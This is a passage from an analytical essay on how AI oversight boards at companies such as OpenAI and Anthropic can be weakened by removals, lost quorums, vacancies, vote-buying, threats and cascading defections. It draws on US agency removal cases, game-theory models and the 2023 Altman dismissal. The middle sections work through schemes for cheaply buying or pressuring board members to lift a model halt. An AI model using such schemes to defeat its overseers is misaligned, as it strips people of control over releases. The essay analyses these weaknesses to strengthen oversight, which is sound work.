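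Staggered terms help boards resist takeovers. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids between 1996 and 2000 in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002). No bidder won control through elections when it could not get around the board's staggered terms. Such terms also raised a typical target's chance of remaining independent from 34% to 61%.

Researchers disagree about whether this resistance is good for the company. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards had lower market values, as one would expect if directors use the protection to keep their jobs despite poor results. But a company with a low value may adopt staggered terms because it fears a takeover. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over several decades and in 2017 reported no sign that adopting staggered terms reduced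 value. Value tended to rise among companies that depended on research or on long relationships with customers and suppliers.

Legal changes provide a better test, because companies didn't choose them. Cohen and Charles Wang studied two Delaware rulings from 2010. The first made staggered boards easier to defeat, and the second, by a higher court, overturned it. The share prices of affected companies rose after the first ruling and fell after the second, which suggests that investors saw staggered boards as harmful. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov later found that the result weakened when they left out very small companies. Robert Daines, Shelley Xin Li and Wang studied a 1990 Massachusetts law that imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated there. Those companies gained value on average, and the gains were mainly among innovative companies.

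All this research measures benefits to shareholders, so it can't settle whether staggering would be good for an AI oversight board. The takeover study is more relevant because it measures how well directors hold out against people trying to replace them. Staggered terms would give the majority on an AI board the same protection, whether it wants to keep a halt in place or approves every release.

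### The attempts to remove Rebecca Slaughter and Lisa Cook

Staggered terms offer little protection if someone can dismiss members early. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners on staggered seven-year terms. The law allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the White House told her that her service was inconsistent with its priorities.

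On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision overruled a 1935 precedent on which many other agencies had relied. The commissioners' terms still end in different years, but a president can now dismiss all five on the same day.

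The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038 (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had called two properties her primary residence in mortgage applications. Cook denies fraud and says Trump wanted her out because she would not give in to pressure over interest rates. Rugaber (2026) notes in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* that no president had previously tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 113 years.

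*Trump v. Cook*, also decided on June 29, kept Cook in office by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court required a president to have cause to remove a governor, and to first give notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing. Courts can review the decision and keep the governor in office while they do. The justices did not fully define cause, but they called for a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

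Procedural protection of this kind can delay a removal but doesn't guarantee that the member keeps the seat. The Court noted that Trump could try again, and in October he set up a three-person committee of inquiry. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) identifies its members as Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. Cook has declined to attend the hearing, which the White House has set for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

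Cook's seat on the Federal Reserve Board matters because the governors are closely divided. Sherman (2026) writes in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that replacing her could give Trump's appointees a majority of the seven. Jerome Powell's term as chairman ended in May, but he also denied Trump a vacancy by staying on as a governor, even though Trump had threatened to fire him if he did.

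Four governors could not set interest rates alone, because five presidents of regional Fed banks also vote. But the governors must approve those presidents' appointments, which last for renewable five-year terms, so a majority of the governors could gradually change who holds the other votes. Similarly, a majority of Anthropic's trustees chooses a majority of its directors.

These rulings concern the US government's powers and do not protect directors of private companies. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general gives members of the company's safety committee no comparable rights. The Slaughter ruling would matter more if Congress created an independent commission to license AI models. Unless the Court made another exception, a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to approve a model.

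### Removals that end a quorum

A removal can also stop a board from deciding anything. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers, workers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. Two seats were already empty when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, complaining that her decisions "unduly disfavored" employers. That left two members. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*, the board lacked a quorum for 345 days and could not decide cases during that time.

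Wilcox sued, and lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court allowed her removal to take effect while the case continued. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court did so partly to avoid the disruption of repeatedly removing and reinstating officials. Cook, by contrast, kept her seat during her lawsuit. When a board is one vote away from a tie or one member away from losing its quorum, whether a member keeps her seat during the dispute can matter more than the final ruling.

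During an earlier loss of quorum, from 2008 to 2010, the labor board's last two members decided nearly 600 cases using authority that a larger board had delegated to them. The Supreme Court ruled in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that they had no power to do so. A committee that loses its quorum may therefore be unable to rely on powers it delegated to the remaining members in advance, unless its governing documents clearly allow this.

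Wilcox's removal first prevented the labor board from acting, and later appointments gave it a majority to reverse earlier decisions. By custom, the board overturns its own precedents only when three members agree. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported that the board was set to begin rethinking union-friendly precedents from Joe Biden's presidency.

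The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is closer to an AI board in its work. It checks whether US counterterrorism programs respect people's privacy, and all of its members except the chair serve part-time. It has five seats and a quorum of three. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members, leaving one person in office. The law that created the board did not expressly protect them from dismissal. Surveillance programs don't need the board's permission to continue, so they kept running with less scrutiny after it lost its quorum.

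The same thing could happen at an AI company that can release models unless a committee orders a halt. If OpenAI's committee has a fixed quorum of three, the departure of three of its probable five members would end its power to stop a release. If Delaware's default rule applies instead, the quorum shrinks with the committee. A three-member committee could meet with two members present, and both would have to vote for a halt. The committee could keep working, but the Foundation could then change its decisions by removing members without replacing them.

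### Anthropic's one-year terms and empty seat

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, the shortest of any body discussed here. Anthropic named five when it announced the trust in 2023: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Only Shah remains. The others now in office are Chris Stubbs, former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic announced Tino Cuéllar's appointment as Bahl and Robinson left, and he too had gone by the time Bernanke joined in June 2026.

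Some of this turnover may be healthy. If Hansen and McMahon's findings carry over, new trustees will work harder to establish a reputation. Short terms also let the trust replace an ineffective member without dismissing them. But short terms make it easy for a majority to entrench itself. Because the trustees choose their successors by majority vote, three who agree could let the other two's terms expire and fill both positions within a year. Those three could also remove and replace the trust's directors on Anthropic's board. A four-to-three vote by the directors to halt a model may therefore last only as long as three trustees support it.

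The trust has also been slow to fill a directorship. Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, left Anthropic's board in May 2026 after two years. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on October 7, nearly five months later. The trustees could fill it themselves, so it could stay empty without anyone outside blocking an appointment.

The vacancy matters most when the directors divide according to who elected them, because the trust's side then needs all four of its votes to halt a model. If each of its directors independently votes to halt a dangerous model with probability 0.7, all four do so 24% of the time. With one of those seats empty, the remaining three cannot impose a halt without help from the other side. Even a seventh director only moderately inclined toward caution would improve the odds of a halt.

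Longer terms for directors may come much later. KSL reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. The trigger, according to Lichtenberg, is 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the company that holds the share. Until then, if most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the general vote, it is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so a deadlock among the founders doesn't leave a seat empty.

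Staggered terms would begin when the directors outside the trust's control lost the founders' protection. The seven seats would be split into groups of three, two and two, so no single annual election could replace a majority. While the trust keeps its four seats, public shareholders could not elect a majority anyway, so staggering would mainly keep the other three directors from being replaced all at once.

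A staggered board might also restrict Anthropic's trust, which exercises its power as a stockholder. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause. Unless Anthropic's charter preserves the trust's right to remove its directors freely, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who refused to vote for a halt. The same restriction would stop a new majority of trustees from quickly removing directors who had voted for a halt.

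## How can outsiders break up a majority?

Outsiders who cannot replace board members may still be able to change how those members vote. Outside pressure means the rewards, threats or social penalties that outsiders attach to a member's vote. After a board votes three to two for a halt, an investor who wants the model released needs to get only one of the three to switch.

Paying a board member for a vote would usually be illegal, but an outsider can offer a contract for the member's company, a gift to the member's university or a seat on another board. Nobody is publicly known to have bought a vote on an AI oversight board. Most of the evidence on whether small boards can resist such offers comes from mathematical models, and some comes from central banks.

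### Two rivals bidding for five votes

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that buying more votes than a decision needs can be cheaper than buying a bare majority if a rival gets the last chance to win votes back. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) set out the simplest version, in which members don't care about the result and take the better offer.

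Suppose a five-member committee has halted a model, and three votes can lift the halt. Investors who want it lifted make their offers to members first. A group that wants to keep the halt sees those offers and can then spend up to $3 million on offers of its own.

If the investors pay only three members, the rival group needs to win back just one and can offer that person all $3 million. The investors must therefore pay each of the three $3 million, or $9 million in total. If they pay four members, the group has to win back two, so $1.5 million each is enough and the total falls to $6 million. If they pay all five, the group has to win back three, and the total is $5 million. In general, if the rival's budget is B and the investors pay k members, they must spend

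k × B / (k − 2).

The cheapest plan for the investors is to buy every vote. A committee might therefore vote five to none to lift a halt because the investors feared that opponents would try to win votes back, rather than because its members agreed.

Requiring more votes to lift the halt raises the amount the investors must spend. Under a four-vote rule, they must spend $7.5 million because the rival needs to win back only two of the five members. Under unanimity, the rival needs only one, so the investors must spend $15 million. The four-vote rule also makes the halt cheaper to defend. If the group defending the halt moves first, it needs 1.25 times the investors' budget, compared with 1.67 times under simple majority.

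The United Nations Security Council is a more extreme case. A resolution needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Le Breton and colleagues calculate that a lobby that moved first would need 6.43 times its rival's budget to pass a resolution. A lobby trying to block one would only have to match its rival's budget, because it could concentrate its money on the permanent members.

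Groseclose and Snyder concluded that bare majorities should be rare. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found that one of their conditions for a bare majority was wrong. Banks also worked out when vote buyers would buy a bare majority and when they would buy everyone.

All these results assume that one side makes the last offer. Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky instead let the two sides keep raising their offers. When both have fixed budgets, each side's strength is its budget plus half the total value that members place on voting its way, and the stronger side wins. This model may be closer to a long dispute over a halt, but its result is less encouraging for the committee. Investors in a leading AI company can probably outspend a safety group, so for the safety group to win, members would have to care a great deal about voting its way.

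An outsider's chance of success also depends on whether members care about how they vote or about what happens. Suppose all three members of a smaller committee badly want to keep a halt, and an outsider offers each of them a modest sum to lift it. A member who expects the other two to accept can't save the halt by refusing, and would lose the money. All three may therefore accept, even though each would have refused if their own vote had decided the outcome.

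### How to lift a halt for five dollars

An outsider can buy a majority for very little by promising to pay extra for decisive votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of a developer who wants to buy a green space that three neighbors own together. All three would lose by selling. The developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote decides the outcome. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies.

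The same scheme works on a committee of five. Suppose each member would regard lifting a halt as a loss of $1 million, and three votes can lift it. An outsider promises each member $1 for a vote to lift the halt, plus another $1 million if that vote is pivotal.

| Other members who vote to lift | If this member refuses | If this member complies | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | The halt stays | The halt stays | $1 |
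| Two | The halt stays | The halt ends | $1, after $1 million in compensation for a $1 million loss |
| Three or four | The halt ends | The halt ends | $1 |

Each member is a dollar better off complying, whatever the others do. The committee votes five to zero to lift the halt. No single vote was pivotal, so the outsider pays $5 in total for a decision that the members regard as a combined loss of $5 million.

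Discussion doesn't help unless members can enforce their promises to one another, because a member who has promised to hold firm still gains a dollar by breaking the promise. Members must believe the outsider's offer, however, so the outsider must be able to pay about $3 million in case exactly three members comply.

A director would probably not accept a written contract like this. But an investor might achieve something similar by privately telling each director that the halt will end anyway, and that anyone blamed for ending it will always have work.

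The scheme fails if lifting the halt requires all five votes, because when all five vote to lift it, each vote is pivotal and the outsider owes every member $1 million. But unanimity protects only the default outcome. If imposing a halt requires a unanimous vote, an outsider who wants the model released can promise every member a large payment for being the only one to vote no. If all five vote no, nobody qualifies for the large payment.

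A four-vote rule can work almost as well as unanimity if one member will never take an offer. Lifting the halt then requires all four of the others, so each of their votes is pivotal and the outsider must pay $4 million. Such a member protects a committee much more under a four-vote rule than under simple majority, where the outsider needs only three of the other four votes.

Dal Bó also suggests letting members vote in secret to require unanimity for a particular decision. If one member can trigger this rule, the outsider has to compensate all five, which costs $5 million. If three must agree, the cost is $3 million. If all five must agree, it is $1 million, since compensating one member is enough to block the switch to unanimity. Letting one member trigger the rule protects best against bribery, but it also gives every member a veto over anything they dislike.

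Dal Bó uses his result to explain why political favors seem so cheap. He cites US data in which interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics. The Georgia legislators who sold a vast tract of land to speculators in the 1790s took bribes of about $1,000 each, and all but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election. Neither example shows that anyone made pivotal offers. Legislators may have already agreed with the groups that gave them money, or the speculators may have found legislators who would sell their votes for very little.

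Costless bribery also depends on there being only one outsider. A second outsider with opposing interests would make counteroffers and drive up the price. But Dal Bó found that the rival may stay out if it costs anything to enter the contest.

### What a secret ballot changes

The outsider has to see how everyone voted to know which votes were pivotal. With a secret ballot, the outsider can base payment only on whether the halt ends. Three of the five members must then gain more from the money than they lose from ending the halt, so the price rises from $5 to slightly more than $3 million.

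Secrecy also has a drawback, because it prevents the public from holding individual members responsible. Suppose that members who publicly vote to lift the halt lose $100,000 in reputation or future work, whatever the result. The outsider can cover this loss for all five and rely on pivotal offers for the rest, at a total cost of about $500,000. With a secret ballot, the public can blame only the committee as a whole, so the outsider must cover both losses for three members, which costs $3.3 million.

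If the reputational loss is more than $1.5 million, public and secret votes cost the outsider the same, but publishing them shows the public whom to replace. Dal Bó therefore prefers secrecy unless the outsiders who hold members accountable are both influential and well informed. He notes that this fits practice at major central banks. The European Central Bank, whose members might feel pressure to favor their own countries, kept votes secret, while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve published theirs. A fit with five central banks is weak evidence for the theory, since they may have chosen their rules for other reasons.

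A small board has a harder time keeping its members' votes secret. Announcing a unanimous decision reveals how everyone voted, and if the board announces a three-to-two vote, any four members who tell each other how they voted can work out the fifth's vote. Confidentiality may not hide the votes of OpenAI's committee from Altman, who sits on the Foundation's board.

### Whether extra members raise the price

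Dal Bó assumes that the outsider knows how much each member would lose. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, drop this assumption. In their model, only the members know what they would lose. The outsider can promise each one a fixed sum for a vote but can't pay extra for pivotal votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also assume that if several patterns of voting are possible, members follow the one most likely to defeat the outsider.

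Suppose each member of a five-person board would lose between zero and $1 million from lifting a halt, with every amount equally likely. Buying exactly three votes would cost $3 million, because each of the three would know that the halt depended on them. Offering money to all five would cost only about $1.04 million, or $207,000 each, because no member is indispensable and so each accepts less. One of the paper's applications is a chief executive who uses small favors to get directors to approve something that benefits him.

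| Votes needed to lift the halt | Two rivals: budget the first needs, as a multiple of the second's | One outsider, pivotal offers | One outsider, fixed offers, losses unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1.5 | Almost nothing | $0.89 million |
| 3 of 5 | 1.67 | Almost nothing | $1.04 million |
| 4 of 7 | 1.75 | Almost nothing | $1.18 million |
| 5 of 9 | 1.8 | Almost nothing | $1.30 million |
| 4 of 5 | 2.5 | Almost nothing | $1.64 million |
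| 5 of 5 | 5 | $5 million | $5 million |

Extra seats make a board a little more expensive to buy. Tripling a board from three members to nine raises the cost of fixed offers by less than half, because each member matters less and accepts less money. Raising the voting threshold increases the cost more. A board of five that needs four votes to lift a halt costs more to buy than a board of nine that needs five, whether or not the outsider has a rival. Adding seats without raising the threshold can make a board cheaper to buy. If a board grows from five members to seven but still needs only three votes to lift a halt, the cost falls from $1.04 million to $0.88 million.

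If five members vote one after another and three votes are enough, the outsider's cost rises to $1.67 million, partly because later voters can see whether the result depends on them. On large committees, voting in turn lowers the cost. This is a point in favor of small boards, although voting in turn also encourages members to copy whoever speaks first.

These figures help compare rules but don't predict what anyone would pay. Apart from the two-rival model, the calculations assume a single outsider, whereas an AI board would hear from investors, employees, governments and campaigners at once. Most of them also assume that the outsider knows what members want. If an outsider misjudged a director, that director might disclose the offer to the press.

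### Threats and blame

Threats can cost an outsider less than rewards, because a threat has to be carried out only if someone disobeys. They also work on people who would never take a bribe. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a leader who wants to be reelected and would always choose good policies if left alone. When interest groups can harass the leader, even an honest and able one chooses good policies only in some circumstances. In an interview with ProMarket, Di Tella gave smear campaigns and expensive lawsuits as examples of such harassment.

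A threat can work even if it is smaller than the harm the member wants to prevent, because the member's vote may not decide the outcome. Suppose keeping a halt in place is worth $1 million to a member who thinks each colleague is equally likely to vote either way. On a board of five, the chance that the other four split two to two is 37.5%, so this member should give in to any threatened loss above $375,000. The threshold is $500,000 on a board of three and $273,000 on a board of nine. Members of smaller boards have more reason to hold out because their votes are more likely to matter, but an outsider has fewer members to threaten.

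Members who feel a duty to vote for a halt, whatever the result, would be harder to frighten than this calculation implies. That is a reason to appoint people who care about how they vote as well as about the outcome, and Dal Bó's results on bribery also suggest doing so.

Threats can affect who agrees to serve. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model bribes and punishment together in *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead"). In their model, punishment makes public office less attractive, so fewer able people seek it. An AI company could also struggle to recruit able directors if its board members became targets of lawsuits or online abuse. Companies can reduce this risk by paying directors' legal costs, but they can't do much to protect directors' reputations.

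Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest making it more costly to harass leaders and more rewarding to hold office, so that leaders have a stronger reason to satisfy voters. On an AI board, higher pay could do harm, because a director who answers to people who want a model released would have more to lose by voting to halt it.

Blame from people who care about the decision is a milder form of pressure and can sometimes help. *Social pressure, transparency, and voting in committees* (2019), a theoretical paper by Alvaro Name-Correa and Huseyin Yildirim, studies members who fear that observers will blame them for an unwelcome vote. Without that fear, members may give too little weight to how their votes affect everyone else, and fear of blame can correct this. Name-Correa and Yildirim therefore favor public votes when social pressure is too weak and secret votes when it is too strong. Public votes are especially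 useful when members are biased or the voting rule is too demanding.

The effect of publishing how each member of an AI board voted depends on who is watching. The downsides of a halt appear sooner than the harm from a missed hazard, so members who vote for a halt would probably get most of the blame, and publishing their names would make a missed hazard more likely. Campaigners and journalists who follow safety decisions closely could instead press members to vote for a halt.

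### When one departure leads to the next

Pressure often works in stages, because members watch what their colleagues do and the first defector makes it easier for others to follow. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who was waiting for one rioter waits for two instead, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

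The same thing can happen on a committee of five that has voted unanimously for a halt. Suppose the first member will switch under pressure, the second will switch after one colleague has, the third after two, the fourth after three and the fifth after four. If outsiders persuade the first member, all five switch. But if the second member instead waits for two colleagues, only the first switches and the halt survives by four votes to one.

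Suppose each member in this example would need $400,000 to abandon the halt if nobody else had, and the price falls by $150,000 with each departure because the blame is shared and holding out seems more futile. The first vote costs $400,000, the second $250,000 and the third $100,000, so the outsider can lift the halt for $750,000 instead of the $1.2 million that three votes would cost at full price. The fourth and fifth members would then switch without being paid.

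In this example, a four-vote rule would protect the halt no better than a three-vote rule, because outsiders who win three votes get the fourth without further effort. A higher threshold helps only if at least two members would hold out after the others had given way.

Whether a larger board slows this kind of collapse depends on how much each departure lowers the price. If each departure on a board of nine also lowers it by $150,000, the five votes the outsider needs still cost a total of $750,000. But if the price depends on the share of colleagues who have left, each departure lowers it by only $75,000, because each director has twice as many colleagues, and the five votes cost $1.25 million. Nobody has measured which assumption better matches how directors behave.

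The order in which an outsider approaches members also matters. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2019) study a leader who approaches committee members one at a time to buy the votes needed to pass a policy they oppose. The leader may pay the first members in full and later ones almost nothing, because once the leader can find the missing votes elsewhere, a member who refuses gives up the payment without stopping the policy.

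Outsiders often can't tell how close a board's majority is to collapse. Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) that people under pressure hide their real opinions, so a regime can look secure until a small event reveals how many people oppose it. In 1991 he used the idea to explain why the revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of those who took part. A unanimous vote for a halt could hide similar opposition. The reverse could also happen. If several directors privately doubt a release, the first to voice those doubts may produce an unexpected majority for a halt.

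### Presidents and central banks

Central banks provide the best measurements of outside pressure, because politicians often want lower interest rates than central bankers think wise. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) used country reports by two business-intelligence firms to count how often 118 central banks faced political pressure from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about one bank in ten, including some with strong legal independence, reportedly faced pressure, mostly to loosen monetary policy.

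Binder also found that pressure went along with higher and more persistent inflation, but that doesn't prove that the banks gave in. Politicians may complain most when a bank is raising rates to fight inflation, and people may expect more inflation because they hear that the bank is under attack. The reports would also leave out any pressure that stayed private.

To get closer to cause and effect, Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses archival records of US presidents' private meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 such contacts, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years. A president may have good reasons to call the Fed, especially in a financial crisis, so a rise in contacts is not necessarily a sign of pressure.

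Historical evidence shows that Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel used that episode to separate pressure from ordinary business in a statistical model of contacts, interest rates, prices and output. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, continued for six months, eventually raises prices by more than 8%, with no lasting benefit to output. The estimate depends heavily on how well one unusual president represents the others, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

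Nixon also put pressure on Burns through the press. In the summer of 1971 his aides planted a false newspaper story that Burns had asked for a large pay rise while urging restraint on everyone else. They also told reporters that Nixon was considering enlarging the Fed's board, which would have diluted the votes of its existing members. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (2006), by the economist Burton Abrams, describes White House recordings in which Nixon pressed Burns directly. The recordings can't show how Burns would have acted without this pressure, and he had his own doubts that higher interest rates could control inflation without losing too many jobs.

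Neither Binder nor Drechsel compared committees of different sizes, so their results don't show whether larger ones resist outside pressure better. But Nixon concentrated on the Fed's chairman, whom the rest of its 12 voters usually followed, instead of trying to win over a majority one by one. An AI committee that defers to its chair would also give outsiders a single target, however many seats it had.

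## What happened when AI boards opposed their companies?

Four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Four days later he was due to return, and three of the four were leaving the board. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which directors and executives testified in 2025 and 2026. Two other bodies have opposed their companies on the public record. The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, voted in 2022 against testing drones armed with Tasers, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has twice asked the company to delay a model.

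Axon's board could only give advice, so it was weaker than the oversight boards discussed so far, but it is useful here because its members published how they split.

| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | Axon's ethics board, 2022 | OpenAI's SSC, up to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Six, down from nine | 12 members voted | Probably four |
| Votes | Four of six to dismiss Altman | Eight to four against a pilot | Not public |
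| Who controlled appointments | The directors themselves | Axon | The OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Who applied pressure | Executives, employees and investors | Axon's chief executive on the board, then departing members and critics on Axon | Nobody, according to the chair |
| How long the decision lasted | Four days | A few weeks, until Axon announced the drones; Axon paused them three days later | Length of the delays not public |

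### How three departures produced a majority

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine directors, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left, Hoffman because his investments in other AI companies had become a conflict of interest and Hurd to run for president. Nobody replaced them, so by November the board had six directors and a majority was four.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified in a deposition on October 1, 2025 that he had considered proposing Sam Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

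Sutskever and three directors from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) supported removing Altman. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. If any one of the four had refused, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed.

Toner's seat had been in doubt only weeks earlier. She had published an article in October that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that he supported the idea at one point. If she had left without being replaced, the other three could still have dismissed Altman by three votes to two, but they could not have done so if one of his allies had taken her seat.

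Secrecy was important because every vote counted. The outside directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with several of the other people involved, and said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Directors who all rely on one document can all be misled by it, as in the earlier example of a shared briefing. But Murati repeated her main complaint under oath, saying in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial,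 former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The outside directors also had their own experience to rely on. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The vote concerned Altman's candor and his attitude to oversight, not whether to release a particular model. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board. Sutskever's memo did accuse Altman of misleading Murati about the safety review of one model, GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had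 gone through that review.

### Four days in November

OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on Friday, November 17, and made Murati interim chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he then quit the company. The four remaining directors had all wanted Altman removed.

The directors had the legal power to appoint whomever they liked to run OpenAI, and by Sunday night they had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the board also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. He opposed it and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Toner has disputed his account.

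Altman's supporters could threaten to leave the board in charge of an empty company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. By Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many had also been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

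Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Someone could hold that view if they believed that humanity, which the mission is meant to benefit, would be better off without OpenAI. At the time, Sutskever was sure this was wrong. The threat therefore mattered much more to him than to Toner, although they had voted the same way three days earlier.

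On Monday Sutskever signed the employees' letter. He told the jury he did it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares and had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal.

After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the board's four votes and could have kept Altman out. In the models of defection described earlier, outsiders succeed by winning over enough members to change the result. At OpenAI they succeeded without winning over that many, because the remaining majority could keep its legal control of the company only by risking the loss of nearly everyone who worked there.

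Late on Tuesday the two sides announced a deal under which Altman would return as chief executive and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The departing directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and the new board commissioned an investigation. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months later. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

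### Why the directors gave way

Altman's dismissal may have failed because the directors prepared badly and explained their reasons poorly. In *OpenAI*, a commentary on Sutskever's deposition, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the dismissal would have worked if the directors had been open about their reasons from the start. OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no example, and neither Sutskever nor Murati told employees what they had told the board. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience.

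The directors' narrow majority may have made it harder to prepare well. To win over employees and investors in advance, they would have had to tell some of them about the plan, and any leak would have given Altman time to change one of the four votes. A board with two votes to spare could have taken that risk more easily. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why the directors stayed silent after the vote. By Friday evening they had nothing left to hide from Altman, though they may still have wanted to protect the people who had confided in them.

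A second explanation is that the directors had no money and almost no support among the staff. Microsoft could offer every employee a job, and Altman's return would probably save the share sale, but the directors could offer neither. On this view, a fuller explanation from the directors would have persuaded some employees, but many would still have signed. It is hard to tell how many, because employees never received one.

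The third possibility is that the decision was wrong. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that reinstated Altman, oversaw the investigation, and OpenAI published only a summary. Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

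David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, took the opposite view. He said a nonprofit's board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. In giving this opinion, he assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts.

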